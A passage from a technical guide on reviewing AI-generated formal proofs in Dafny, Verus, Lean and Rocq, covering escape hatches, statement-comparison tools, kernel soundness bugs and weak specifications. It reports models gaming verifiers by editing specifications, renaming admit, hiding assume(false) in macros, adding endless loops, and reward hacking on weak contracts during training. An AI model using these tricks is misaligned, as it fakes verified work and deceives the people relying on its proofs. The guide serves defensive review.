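Two other gaps don't involve an assumed claim. The clause `decreases *` switches off the termination check, so a method that loops forever satisfies every postcondition because it never returns a result that could violate one. The method has to declare `decreases *` in its header, so the clause is visible next to the contract. Dafny also verifies only the files named on the command line by default. If an included file contains a lemma with a broken proof, Dafny won't check the proof unless the reviewer names that file too or adds `--verify-included-files`.

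The command `dafny audit` reports each place in a program where verification depends on something unproved. Each finding points to a declaration and gives the reason, such as an `{:axiom}` attribute. Unlike Lean's command, it doesn't work out which results depend on which assumptions, so the reviewer should treat every finding as an assumption behind the whole program until they have looked at it.

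### Verus

Verus has its own versions of most of these. `assume(P)` works as in Dafny, and `admit()` makes Verus accept whatever remains to be proved at that point. Both are useful while writing a proof, but a finished proof should contain neither.

The attribute `external_body` makes Verus use a function's contract without checking its body. According to Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components*, this creates an axiom when the attribute is on a proof function, which exists only for verification, and an unproved specification when it is on a function that runs. An axiom can also be written with the shorter form `axiom fn`. A related attribute, `external`, makes Verus ignore an item completely. On a function, this adds no assumption by itself, because verified code can't call the function directly. Developers usually call it from inside an `external_body` function, whose unchecked contract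 is the assumption.

`assume_specification` attaches a contract to an existing library function without changing its code. Verus's *Calling unverified code from verified code* uses it for `swap`, a Rust standard library function that exchanges two values. The contract is that `a` ends up with the old value of `b` and `b` ends up with the old value of `a`. Verus's own library, vstd, contains many such contracts, so almost every Verus proof depends on some of them.

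Verus's guide documents no command that lists the assumptions behind a proof, which leaves the reviewer to search the source.

### Searching the text or asking the checker

In Lean or Rocq, having the checker list the assumptions a theorem depends on is more reliable than searching the source for words such as `sorry`, `assume` and `axiom`. The search is quick, but it can miss assumptions that the list includes. In Lean, a proof that ends in an error becomes `sorryAx` even if nobody typed `sorry`, and `bv_decide` adds axioms that nobody declared. An imported library can contain an axiom that the search never reaches. The search can also match harmless words that the list leaves out, such as those in a comment or in an unfinished lemma that the theorem doesn't use.

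A search is the main option for Verus, and the best documented one is by Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*. They translated descriptions of distributed systems into Verus from TLA+, a modelling language that companies such as Amazon use, and had AI agents prove properties of them. The agents proved more than 3,000 properties, far too many for anyone to read.

Each solution has to pass two checks besides Verus itself. A program called lynette compares the solution with the original task and rejects any change to the contracts, the definitions they use or the code that runs. It deliberately ignores the insides of proofs, so that the agent can prove lemmas however it likes, which means that it would accept a proof consisting of `admit()`. The second check covers that case by rejecting every escape hatch that is in the solution but wasn't in the task. The researchers'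 examples show why a simple search for `admit(` or `assume(` in the proof wouldn't be enough:

- The agent can import `admit` under another name, such as `shh`, and then call `shh()`.
- It can define a macro, a shorthand that Rust expands before compiling, and have it expand to `assume(false)`.
- It can write a lemma called `any_fact` whose postcondition is `false`, and mark it `external_body` or `axiom`. Any proof that calls the lemma can then establish any claim.

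The checks run under a different user account from the agent's, so the agent can't alter the verdict.

A list of forbidden constructs has to be updated as the language changes. For example, Verus's page on trusted components mentions the attribute `external_fn_specification`, while its newer pages use `assume_specification` for the same purpose. A filter that checked only for the older name would miss the newer one. The reviewer can also compare the model's output with the original task, because anything the model added outside ordinary proof steps is worth checking, whether or not it is on a list.

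Strelbytska and colleagues gave eleven models three attempts at each task and looked at how the attempts ended on tasks that a model never solved. On VerusBench, a set of 150 short functions, 5% of 1,065 such attempts ended with a proof that verified but failed the checks because the model had edited the task's code or specification. The share was much higher for some models, including GPT-5.6-terra (27% of 66 attempts) and Grok-4.5 (24% of 21). On two sets of TLA-Verus tasks, the share was 1% and 0%. They don't report how often agents tried `assume` or `admit`.

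These figures are weak evidence of how often models cheat overall. They leave out tasks that a model solved at least once, as well as forbidden edits that it made and then withdrew. Some of the edits may have been innocent attempts to make the code easier to verify. The results on the two benchmarks probably differ partly because the model had more opportunity to make forbidden edits on VerusBench, where it returned the whole file. On the TLA-Verus tasks, it returned only the body of the proof, and the testing program put the original statement back around it. That arrangement is easy to copy, and it prevents most forbidden edits rather than just detecting them.

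### Which assumptions to accept

Reviewers have to allow some assumptions, since most useful programs call an operating system or a library that nobody has verified. Strelbytska and colleagues found that some of their properties needed extra assumptions, and they consider it an open problem to decide when adding one is fair. A workable rule for a reviewer is to accept an assumption only if it describes code outside the project, and then to read it as part of the theorem statement.

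The contract for `swap` passes because the function belongs to Rust's standard library and anyone can compare the two-line contract with the library's documentation. Verus's guide also has an example that fails, a Fibonacci function marked `external_body`. The code is correct, but it belongs to the project, and Verus could check it if somebody supplied the loop invariants. If a model can't prove such a function, the reviewer should count it as unverified and read its body like any other code.

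Being outside the project isn't enough, because the description of the outside code may be wrong. Dafny's manual gives this contract for a random-number generator written in another language:

```dafny
method {:extern} Random(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r < n
```

The contract promises something impossible when `n` is 0, because no natural number is less than 0. Suppose the body of `Largest` is `m := s[0];` followed by `var r := Random(0);`. After the call, Dafny assumes both that `r` is at least 0 and that `r` is less than 0. It can derive the postcondition from that contradiction, so it accepts the wrong program. The body of `Largest` contains no escape hatch, and the only fault is a missing precondition in a contract that a hurried reader would approve. The manual notes that `n` must be positive and suggests adding `requires n != 0`.

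Several other mistakes are common enough to look for. Dafny's manual warns about contracts that omit something the external code modifies, and about declaring something as a function when it can give different answers to the same input. If a program declares a clock this way, Dafny will treat two readings taken at different times as equal. In Verus, a contract for a trait, which is an interface that many types can implement, needs particular care because Verus assumes that every implementation satisfies the contract, including future ones.

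Ideally, the reviewer writes the permitted assumptions into the challenge file before the model starts. The check is then mechanical, since any assumption that isn't in the challenge file is a reason to reject the solution. If the model reports that the proof needs another assumption, a person can treat that like a request to change the statement.

The proof gives no evidence for the remaining assumptions, so they need testing. *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts*, part of the documentation for HAMR, a tool that generates code for embedded systems, makes this point about everything marked `external_body`. In Dafny, a small wrapper can continue the testing after release by calling the external function and checking its result with `expect`. If `Random` returns a wrong result, the program stops before the verified code can rely on it.

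## Rechecking the proof against the statement that was reviewed

A model can return a valid proof with no forbidden assumptions, but of a different theorem from the one that was reviewed. The simplest way to do this is to edit the specification. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) trained models to write Verus proofs and found that this was the most common form of cheating, and that small models were especially prone to cheat.

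### Turning a promise into an assumption

One of their examples is a lemma about sets of natural numbers. Its precondition is that a set contains exactly the numbers below some bound, and it has to prove that the set is finite and has that many elements. The model deleted the word `ensures`, so the two postconditions joined the list of preconditions above them:

$$P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x) \quad\text{became}\quad \big(P(x) \land Q(x)\big) \Rightarrow \text{true}.$$

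The second formula is true for any $P$ and $Q$. Verus verifies each function separately, so it would report a problem only where other code calls the lemma and now has to prove $Q$ itself. If the task contains only the lemma, nothing calls it and Verus reports success.

To catch such edits, the researchers parse the original program and the model's version into syntax trees, which break code into nested pieces. They then compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each function's specification. The smallest pieces, such as variable names, are hashed from their text. Each larger piece's hash combines its type with the hashes of its parts, so changing a single symbol changes the hash of the whole specification. The checker looks up every original function by name in the new program and rejects the program if a function is missing or its specification's hash has changed. Spacing doesn't affect the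 hash, and the model can add its own lemmas.

This comparison also rejects harmless edits, such as rewriting `a <= b` as `b >= a`, but a model doesn't have to make such edits. The published algorithm leaves unclear whether a function's "specification" includes the body of a definition that the contract uses, such as what it means for a list to be sorted. If it doesn't, that would be a more serious problem, because a model could redefine "sorted" and leave every fingerprint unchanged.

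In another trick from the same study, the model leaves the specification unchanged and adds no assumptions. It puts an endless loop just before the function would return, which `decreases *` also allows in Dafny. Verus has since blocked this by requiring a termination argument for every loop.

The researchers warn that without such filters a model cheats more and more as training goes on. They train each round's model on programs that the previous round's model wrote and Verus accepted, and a program that cheats is far more likely to be accepted. Suppose that 5% of the programs in one round cheat and all of those pass, while 22% of the honest ones pass, which is about the share that Verus accepted in the study's first round. The share of cheating programs in the next round's training data would be

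$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.22} \approx 19\%.$$

If the next model cheats at that rate, the share after one more round is about 52%. The 5% starting share is hypothetical, but any share above zero grows the same way as long as cheating is rewarded more than honest work.

### Lean's comparator, step by step

Lean has a tool called comparator for checking a proof against a fixed statement. Lean's developers first built it for a series of competitions in which language models submit proofs. Lean's *Comparator* describes how it works:

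1. The reviewer writes the challenge file, which contains the theorem statement and its definitions, somewhere the model can't reach.
2. Comparator builds the challenge and the model's solution separately, each in a sandbox that restricts where the build can write.
3. It exports both results to a simple format that lists every definition, theorem and proof term.
4. It checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement, directly or through other definitions, is the same in both.
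5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the reviewer permitted.
6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel, and through other kernels if the reviewer asks for them.

The sandbox is necessary because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean compiles it, so a malicious solution could otherwise rewrite the challenge file during its own build. The export protects against doctored compiled files, which could corrupt the program that reads them because Lean loads them straight into memory without validating them. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the exported format also lets a kernel check the proof without trusting the much larger part of Lean that turns source text into proof terms.

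Step 4 compares the statement's exported form rather than its source text. Lean lets a file define its own notation, so a solution could make `≤` stand for a relation that always holds. The theorem would look the same as the reviewer's, but its exported form would refer to a different relation, so comparator would reject it. The comparison also covers basic definitions that the kernel treats specially.

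According to Lean's manual, a solution that comparator accepts proves the same statement as the challenge, uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones, and passes every kernel that the reviewer selected. An older tool, lean4checker, replays compiled proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that a file added without a kernel check, but it doesn't compare the statement with anything. The check marks in the editor provide even less assurance. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them beside a nonsensical proof that exploits a faulty string function outside the kernel.

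Comparator's guarantees depend on several assumptions. The challenge file must match what the reviewer meant, and the reviewer has to trust everything the file imports and the project's build configuration. The sandbox and comparator's code must work correctly. Lean's logic must be consistent, and no single proof can be able to exploit bugs in all the selected kernels.

It is also important not to compile the solution on the same machine before the check, because this could alter the challenge. A model writing a proof compiles its solution repeatedly, so the final check should not run on the machine the model used. Copying only the solution's source files to a fresh machine, along with a challenge file the model never had access to, avoids the problem.

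Lean users have disagreed about how much of this is necessary. In a Zulip Chat Archive (2025) discussion, one participant argued that the rule guards against hacking too sophisticated for the AI of the time, and that comparator is the best checker available even for people who break the rule. Another, Chris Henson, suggested deleting the project's build directory first, which removes doctored compiled files but doesn't undo a change to the challenge file. Since then, models have helped people find flaws in the kernel, so it is no longer safe to assume that such attacks are beyond them, and the risk outweighs the small expense of a fresh machine.

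### When the implementation is the gap

In mathematics, the theorem statement is usually complete and only the proof is missing. With code, the implementation is missing too. The challenge file for `listMax` had one `sorry` in place of the function and another in place of the proof. Lean calls the first kind of gap a definition hole, and the reviewer has to list it in comparator's configuration:

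```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "definition_names": ["listMax"],
  "theorem_names": ["listMax_spec"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The last line adds nanoda as a second kernel. The challenge contains no implementation of `listMax`, so Comparator has nothing to compare the model's version with. It checks only that the model's version has the right name and type, uses no forbidden axioms, and passes the kernel.

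In one Lean example, a solver must define a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solution can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, so that the theorem states only that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation says that every solution with a definition hole needs an additional check, possibly by a person.

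Programs can fill holes in equally unhelpful ways. If `compress` and `decompress` are both holes, the do-nothing pair of functions that satisfies the round-trip law is a valid solution. `listMax` seems safer, because `Spec` allows only one result for each list. But a model could still submit this:

```lean
noncomputable def listMax (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) : Int :=
  Classical.choose (max_exists xs h)
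```

Here `max_exists` is a lemma that every nonempty list has a largest element, and `Classical.choose` turns the fact that something exists into a value with the required property. The function has the right type, uses only a standard axiom, and provably satisfies `Spec`, but it can't run because it contains no method for finding the element. Comparator would still accept it, since the kernel doesn't check whether a definition can run.

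The reviewer can detect this problem without reading the implementation by compiling a short program that calls `listMax`, because Lean won't compile code that depends on a `noncomputable` definition. The reviewer should also search the solution for `implemented_by` and `extern`, which can attach different compiled code to a definition. Comparator can't detect this because the exported file contains only the logical definition.

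The reviewer can prevent other problems when writing the challenge. Only code that will eventually run should be a hole, never a definition such as `Spec`. When the statement leaves the model a choice, as the round-trip law does, it is usually better to add another theorem than to inspect the code more closely. For compression, that theorem could limit the output size for certain inputs.

### Letting the reviewer's file call the solution

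Dafny and Verus users mostly rely on comparisons of source text or syntax, such as the contract lock for Dafny and the lynette program for Verus. They can also get the verifier to do the comparison, because a caller can use only what a function's contract promises. For the Dafny version of the running example, the reviewer keeps this file:

```dafny
include "solution.dfy"

method Check(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
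  requires s != []
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall i | 0 <= i < |s| :: s[i] <= m
{
  m := Largest(s);
}
```

Dafny accepts `Check` only if the model's contract for `Largest` is at least as strong as the reviewer's. If the model added the precondition `|s| == 1`, Dafny would reject the call, because `Check` requires only that `s` isn't empty. If the model dropped `m in s`, Dafny couldn't prove the first postcondition of `Check`. If the model used `decreases *` to permit an endless loop, Dafny would reject the call unless `Check` permitted one too. Extra postconditions are harmless. A similar file in Verus would have exposed the lemma with the missing `ensures`.

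This method works only if every definition in the reviewer's contract, such as a predicate for sorted lists, comes from a file that the model can't edit. It also doesn't detect assumed claims, so the reviewer still has to search for `assume` and the other escape hatches and make sure that Dafny verifies the included file and not just `Check`.

Dafny and Verus have no equivalent of the later steps, in which comparator exports the proof and other kernels check it. Rechecking a proof in either one means running the same verifier and solver again on a clean machine, with options the reviewer chose. That protects against a doctored set-up but not a bug in the verifier. The solver certificates that Philipp collected for Verus and the verified version of Dafny's verifier by Nezamabadi and colleagues each cover part of this gap.

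Rocq is closer to Lean. The reviewer can write a final file that restates the theorem using the reviewer's own definitions and proves it in one step by citing the model's theorem. Rocq's kernel accepts that step only if the two statements match after it unfolds their definitions. Loading the solution with `Require` but without `Import` keeps the solution's notation from changing how Rocq reads the reviewer's text. `Print Assumptions` then lists the axioms the proof depends on, and `rocqchk` rechecks the compiled proof. The reviewer has to set up these checks and provide a sandbox, since Rocq projects can also run code during a build.

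Researchers have also written a type checker for Rocq's logic and proved it correct in Rocq itself. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* reports that the work uncovered an incompleteness bug in the official checker, which the developers fixed in version 8.14. The bug could make the checker reject something valid, but it couldn't make a false theorem pass.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

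On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was false, but it contained no `sorry`. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, another Lean kernel, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

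Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the error to data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are stored in a list. To process such a type, the official kernel generates an auxiliary version of it. Parts of the original could disappear from that version, and the kernel never checked them. An earlier stage of Lean does check those parts, so ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, but code that sends definitions directly to the kernel could.

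nanoda had a different bug. It checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it omitted a check elsewhere, and the proof used an expression that took advantage of both omissions. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported Lean's. The postmortem says that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

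On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. Lean's release note warns that the bug could be exploited even through comparator and advises anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the kernel's code. A second kernel therefore gives much less protection if it copies the first one's design. Carneiro has also proved parts of lean4lean correct, and that work exposed a separate soundness bug.

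Kumar's wasn't the only kernel bug that summer. The table lists the main ones, with the release that fixed each.

| Release | What the official kernel got wrong | Would another kernel have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, July 22 | left out a check on definitions that Lean treats as opaque | not needed, because the bug didn't affect comparator |
| 4.32.2, July 28 | skipped parts of some nested data types | yes, if nanoda was up to date |
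| 4.33.0, August 10 | failed to recognize some types as propositions | yes |
| 4.33.1, August 21 | gave answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | yes, nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| 4.33.1, August 21 | misjudged whether some terms were propositions | not nanoda, which accepted the false proof, but probably lean4lean |

The first bug mattered least because it required malicious code to run in the same process as the kernel, and comparator runs them in separate processes. Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) sorts that release's fixes by whether they affect comparator. Most of the soundness bugs didn't affect it, but two, Kumar's and the one in the table's third row, were still exploitable after export and would have let an invalid proof pass comparator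 if it used only the official kernel.

AI also played a large part in the August discoveries. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) credits Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models, with reporting the bug about the order of questions. An OpenAI agent then used the bug to produce two different false proofs. The same release fixed faults in Lean's runtime and in an arithmetic library. Other kernels avoid these faults if they don't use that software. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that the next release added more checks to the kernel after further adversarial testing with AI.

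These cases show that models can find and exploit kernel bugs when people ask them to. In these cases, no model exploited a kernel on its own initiative to pass an ordinary programming task, and editing a specification or adding an assumption is much easier. But each check that blocks those easier methods makes exploiting the kernel relatively more rewarding.

### How much several kernels help

Kumar's proof needed one bug in each of two kernels. Each extra kernel adds another bug to find, and a single proof has to exploit all of them. The protection also improves over time because developers fix reported bugs.

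Lean now comes with five kernels: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Comparator's `--paranoid` option checks a proof with several of them. Con-leche's and con-ron's developers have verified their kernels, which is a strong defence against programming errors, though someone still has to check the proof that each kernel is correct.

The extra checking takes little processor time. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, measures how long each one takes to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. In late November 2026, the official kernel needed about 34 minutes of processor time and nanoda 16. The total for all five checkers was just under two hours, and most verified programs are far smaller than Mathlib.

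The Arena also gives each checker 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all of them, while con-leche and con-ron rejected 94 and declined to process the other three. Of the 36 listed checkers, many of them variants of one another, only one still accepted the test for Kumar's bug. These results are good evidence that developers have fixed known bugs, but much weaker evidence about undiscovered ones.

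People have found bugs of this kind in many proof assistants besides Lean, including the long-established Isabelle, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's blog, Machine Logic.

*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* reports that people who looked at Kumar's proof could tell it was cheating, and so could Claude. Its author bets that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI, which another participant disputes. That bet matters less to someone who reviews only the statement than the fact that people caught Kumar's proof by reading it. They had good reason to read it, because a disproof of a famous conjecture invites suspicion. A theorem that a function returns the largest element of a list doesn't, and when only the statement is reviewed, nobody reads the proof. One easy safeguard is to have another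 model check the proof for code that communicates directly with the kernel, which an ordinary program proof doesn't need. Another is to keep the exported proof and recheck it with the updated kernels whenever a release fixes a soundness bug.

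## Reading a statement for what it fails to require

A proof can pass every check so far and still prove a badly chosen statement. A statement that requires too much is easy to notice, because no correct program meets it and the model uses up its budget without finding a proof. But when a statement requires too little, the proof only gets easier and nothing looks wrong, so a reviewer has to read mainly for what is missing.

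### Weak versions of the largest-element contract

A contradictory precondition can come from a small slip. Suppose someone wants a version of `Largest` for lists that are already in increasing order:

```dafny
method LargestSorted(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires s != []
  requires forall i, j | 0 <= i < |s| && 0 <= j < |s| :: s[i] < s[j]
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall i | 0 <= i < |s| :: s[i] <= m
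{
  m := s[0] - 1;
}
```

The author meant to compare each element with the later ones but left out `i < j`. The two positions can therefore be the same, so the line requires `s[0] < s[0]`. No nonempty list satisfies that, so $P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$ is true for every $x$, and Dafny accepts a body that always returns a wrong answer. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the same fault in a Lean problem about the smallest period of a sequence. One hypothesis was that no smaller number is a period, but zero is trivially a period of any sequence, so nothing could meet the hypotheses.

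A precondition can also be satisfiable and still exclude most of the inputs that matter. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of textbook results that AI agents translated into Lean, describes a theorem about matrices of every size whose Lean version is seven separate theorems, for sizes 1 to 7. The equivalent for `Largest` would be an extra `requires |s| <= 7`.

A faulty postcondition usually leaves out a requirement. Without `ensures m in s`, the contract accepts any result that is large enough. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so no single constant works for every list. But in a Verus version with 64-bit integers, a function could satisfy the contract by always returning 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the type's largest value.

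Omissions are harder to see when the remaining clause sounds complete. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a binary search that should return the position of `x` in an array, or −1 if `x` is absent. One possible postcondition is that if the result is a valid position, the element there is `x`. A function that always returns −1 satisfies it, because −1 is never a valid position.

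Sometimes a promise is true of every output. Suppose the reviewer wants the Lean `Spec` to cover the empty list too, with 0 as the answer:

```lean
def Spec (xs : List Int) (m : Int) : Prop :=
  xs = [] → m = 0 ∧ xs ≠ [] → m ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ m
```

In Lean, "and" binds more tightly than the arrow, so this line is one nested rule, although it looks like two rules, one for each case. It means that if `xs` is empty, then if `m` is 0 and `xs` is not empty, then `m` is the largest element. The definition therefore restricts `m` only when the list is both empty and nonempty, which is impossible. Putting each rule in its own parentheses fixes the definition.

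A specification can leave an edge case unconstrained even when every clause is sensible. Someone writing a Dafny function to find the largest element of a list might replace the precondition `s != []` with the postcondition `ensures s != [] ==> m in s`. The function then accepts an empty list but can return anything for it. If it returns 0, the caller can't tell from the result whether the list was empty or its largest element was 0.

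Finally, the request may be ambiguous. One person will say the second-largest element of [5, 5, 3] is 5, and another will say 3. Each reading leads to a precise statement and a valid proof. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, because what the user meant isn't written down anywhere.

### Who has to meet the precondition

Verified code that called `LargestSorted` would expose its contradictory precondition, because the caller would have to prove `s[0] < s[0]`. A test can also serve as the caller. Each of the 110 programs that Faria and colleagues collected comes with a test method, which Dafny checks without running. Dafny would reject a test that called their binary search on the array [2, 1], because the contract requires a sorted array.

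The outermost functions of a system have no verified caller. A function that handles web requests, reads files or serves unverified Java code gets its inputs from a source that hasn't been proved to meet the precondition, and the compiled program doesn't check it. A precondition that no input meets can therefore remain through every release. So can one that is merely too strict, and the function will still run on the inputs it excludes, with no proof of what happens. The safest contract for an outermost function has no precondition and specifies an error value for inputs the function can't handle.

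In Lean, it matters where the condition appears. If `xs ≠ []` were a hypothesis of the theorem but not an argument of `listMax`, other code could call the function on an empty list without causing an error in Lean.

### Operations that never fail

Lean's logic requires a function to return a value for every input, so its libraries define results where ordinary mathematics has none. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list three that often cause trouble: 2 / 0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 on natural numbers.

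To see how this can weaken a statement, suppose `listMax` works on natural numbers and its second clause says that `m` minus any element is at least zero:

```lean
∀ x ∈ xs, m - x ≥ 0
```

On integers, this means the same as `x ≤ m`. For the list [3, 5] and the wrong answer 3, it would fail because 3 − 5 is −2. On natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, so the clause holds, as it does for every list and every `m`. The only remaining requirement is `m ∈ xs`, which a function that returns the first element satisfies.

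List access has a similar trap. In Lean, `xs[i]!` is the element at position `i`, or a default value if that position doesn't exist. The default for integers is 0. If someone writes "`m` is in the list" as `∃ i, xs[i]! = m`, then 0 passes as the maximum of [−3, −5], because `xs[7]!` is 0 and 0 is at least as large as both elements.

Rocq's natural-number subtraction also returns zero when the result would be negative. Dafny is safer here because it rejects a contract that might divide by zero or index outside a sequence, and subtracting one `nat` from another gives an integer that can be negative.

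Such faults are common enough to be worth searching for with software. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems, which produced 4,833 findings. Only 398 came with a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample. The variants share many problems and some warnings are harmless, so these numbers don't give an error rate.

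### Half of CLEVER's specifications were wrong

An audit examined CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 small programming tasks. People wrote a reference specification for each task. A model reads the task's description, writes its own specification and proves it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three agent systems, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on all 161 CLEVER tasks. An agent that couldn't finish a proof could report that the specification was wrong if it gave an argument or a counterexample. The researchers compiled a list of errors from Claude's reports and sent it to the CLEVER team, who accepted every finding. The list classed 80 of the 161 reference specifications as arguably wrong and included one more task with a faulty helper function.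 It didn't draw on the other two systems' reports, but at least one of those systems also reported a faulty reference in 77 of the 81 cases.

The table shows the kinds of error. Five specifications had two kinds, so the numbers add up to 85.

| Kind of error | Specifications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "P and Q" where the author meant "if P then Q" | 15 | no program can meet the specification when a modulus is 0 |
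| missing parentheses | 12 | a rule about swapping upper and lower case has no effect, so unchanged text passes |
| "for all" over inputs it shouldn't cover | 7 | a missing case for 0 makes the specification impossible to meet |
| natural-number arithmetic | 4 | a strength that should be negative becomes 0 |
| default value outside a list or string | 4 | an empty string's first letter counts as the vowel A |
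| wrong number type | 3 | every number counts as even |
| "or" clause that is trivially true | 3 | the result doesn't have to be the longest item |
| "there exists" clause that is trivially true | 2 | an empty list passes |
| wrong meaning | 21 | the smallest prime instead of the largest |
| missing requirement | 8 | the inner digits of a binary number can be anything |
| missing edge case | 4 | a separator follows the only element of a list |
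| requirement too strict | 2 | the tolerance is too tight for answers with two decimals |

The first eight rows are slips in writing Lean, and they affect 48 of the 80 specifications. The most common one, in the top row, would appear in the running example if `Spec` began with `xs ≠ [] ∧`. `Spec` would then be false for the empty list whatever the function returned. Replacing the `∧` with an arrow would make the condition a guard. A reader who knows exactly what the function should do, but not how Lean groups symbols or handles missing list elements, is unlikely to catch these errors. The errors in the remaining rows can be found without knowing Lean, by carefully comparing the specification with the description. One of these rows includes a specification for the second-smallest element that never requires the result to be in the list.

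Proving programs against these specifications exposed only about half of the errors. Of the 81 faulty tasks, Claude proved a program correct on 34, GPT-5.4 on 33 and Kimi on 24. In an exploratory comparison, Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 tasks whose error had probably weakened the specification, but on only 21 of the other 64. Attempting a proof is therefore least likely to expose weakened specifications, which are the errors a reviewer most needs to find.

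Comparing two specifications can also miss flaws. CLEVER's equivalence theorem holds whenever no program can meet either specification, and Claude proved two equivalences that were vacuous in this way.

Once the researchers set the faulty references aside, the agents looked much stronger. Of the 157 tasks whose fixed parts were sound, Claude completed 151 (96.2%), writing an acceptable specification of its own and then a program with a proof that it met that specification. GPT-5.4 completed 90.4% and Kimi 75.2%. These rates are less certain than the proofs behind them because the agents themselves judged whether a specification was acceptable, though the researchers inspected Claude's judgments.

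On 13 tasks, the agents' specifications differed from the reference, but both were defensible readings of the description. One task was to find a root of a polynomial. The reference accepts an approximate root, while all the agents' specifications require an exact one. No program could satisfy the agents' specifications, because the function has to return a rational number and some polynomials, such as $x^3 + 2$, have no rational root. Across all the disagreements of this kind, the researchers recorded 142 differences, and 73 concerned which inputs are valid and what should happen at the boundary, so that is a good place for a reviewer to look first.

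CLEVER's specifications cover short, well-known functions, and people wrote them for a benchmark about getting specifications right. Half were still wrong, which is strong evidence that a statement isn't trustworthy just because a person wrote it. The risk is probably lower for someone specifying their own product, who writes far fewer statements and has more at stake in each.

Expert review doesn't remove the problem either. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, requires every contribution to be reviewed by someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Contributors have still had to fix 291 wrong statements, counting only the errors somebody noticed. In at least 83% of those cases, the original wording was accurate and explicit, so the fault came from the translation into Lean.

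Models make different mistakes from people. In Sosso and colleagues' first run, Claude blamed its own specification in 10 tasks. After the researchers gave it short guidelines, it did so in only two. Its errors were most often missing requirements and rarely mistakes in Lean.

### Training a model on weak contracts

A model doesn't have to set out to exploit a weak contract. Training can produce the same result by rewarding whatever the verifier accepts.

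In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 programming problems in Dafny. The model received a reward of 1 for a program that verified, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 otherwise. A filter blocked rewards for programs that altered the contracts or used escape hatches such as `assume false`. On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

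Tan then examined the model's answers to five of those problems and found that some had succeeded trivially. One problem's only postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the model's program was `result := 0`. Another problem was to compute the remaining area of a farm. Its contract defined a helper function that computed it, and the model returned the helper's value.

Both answers defeat the purpose of a benchmark, but they are quite different for a reviewer. If the helper is right, a program that calls it gives the right area, and the reviewer only has to read the helper as part of the statement. The program that returns 0 has an equally valid proof but is wrong for almost every input.

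To clean up the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each Dafny problem in the vericoding benchmark on how difficult it was, how faithful its specification was to the description, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Only 1,149 of 2,334 problems passed. Training on these was much harder, and the average reward peaked at 0.247 before falling to 0.097. A later version, which let the model revise its program after seeing the verifier's errors, raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

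Five problems are too few to tell how much of the original gain came from weak contracts. The filter also removed the easiest problems, which would have lowered the scores even if every contract had been sound. But the examples show that a filter against edited contracts doesn't help when the original contract is weak. They also suggest rereading the statement when a supposedly difficult function has a one-line implementation, which is easy to spot.

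### How well people spot errors

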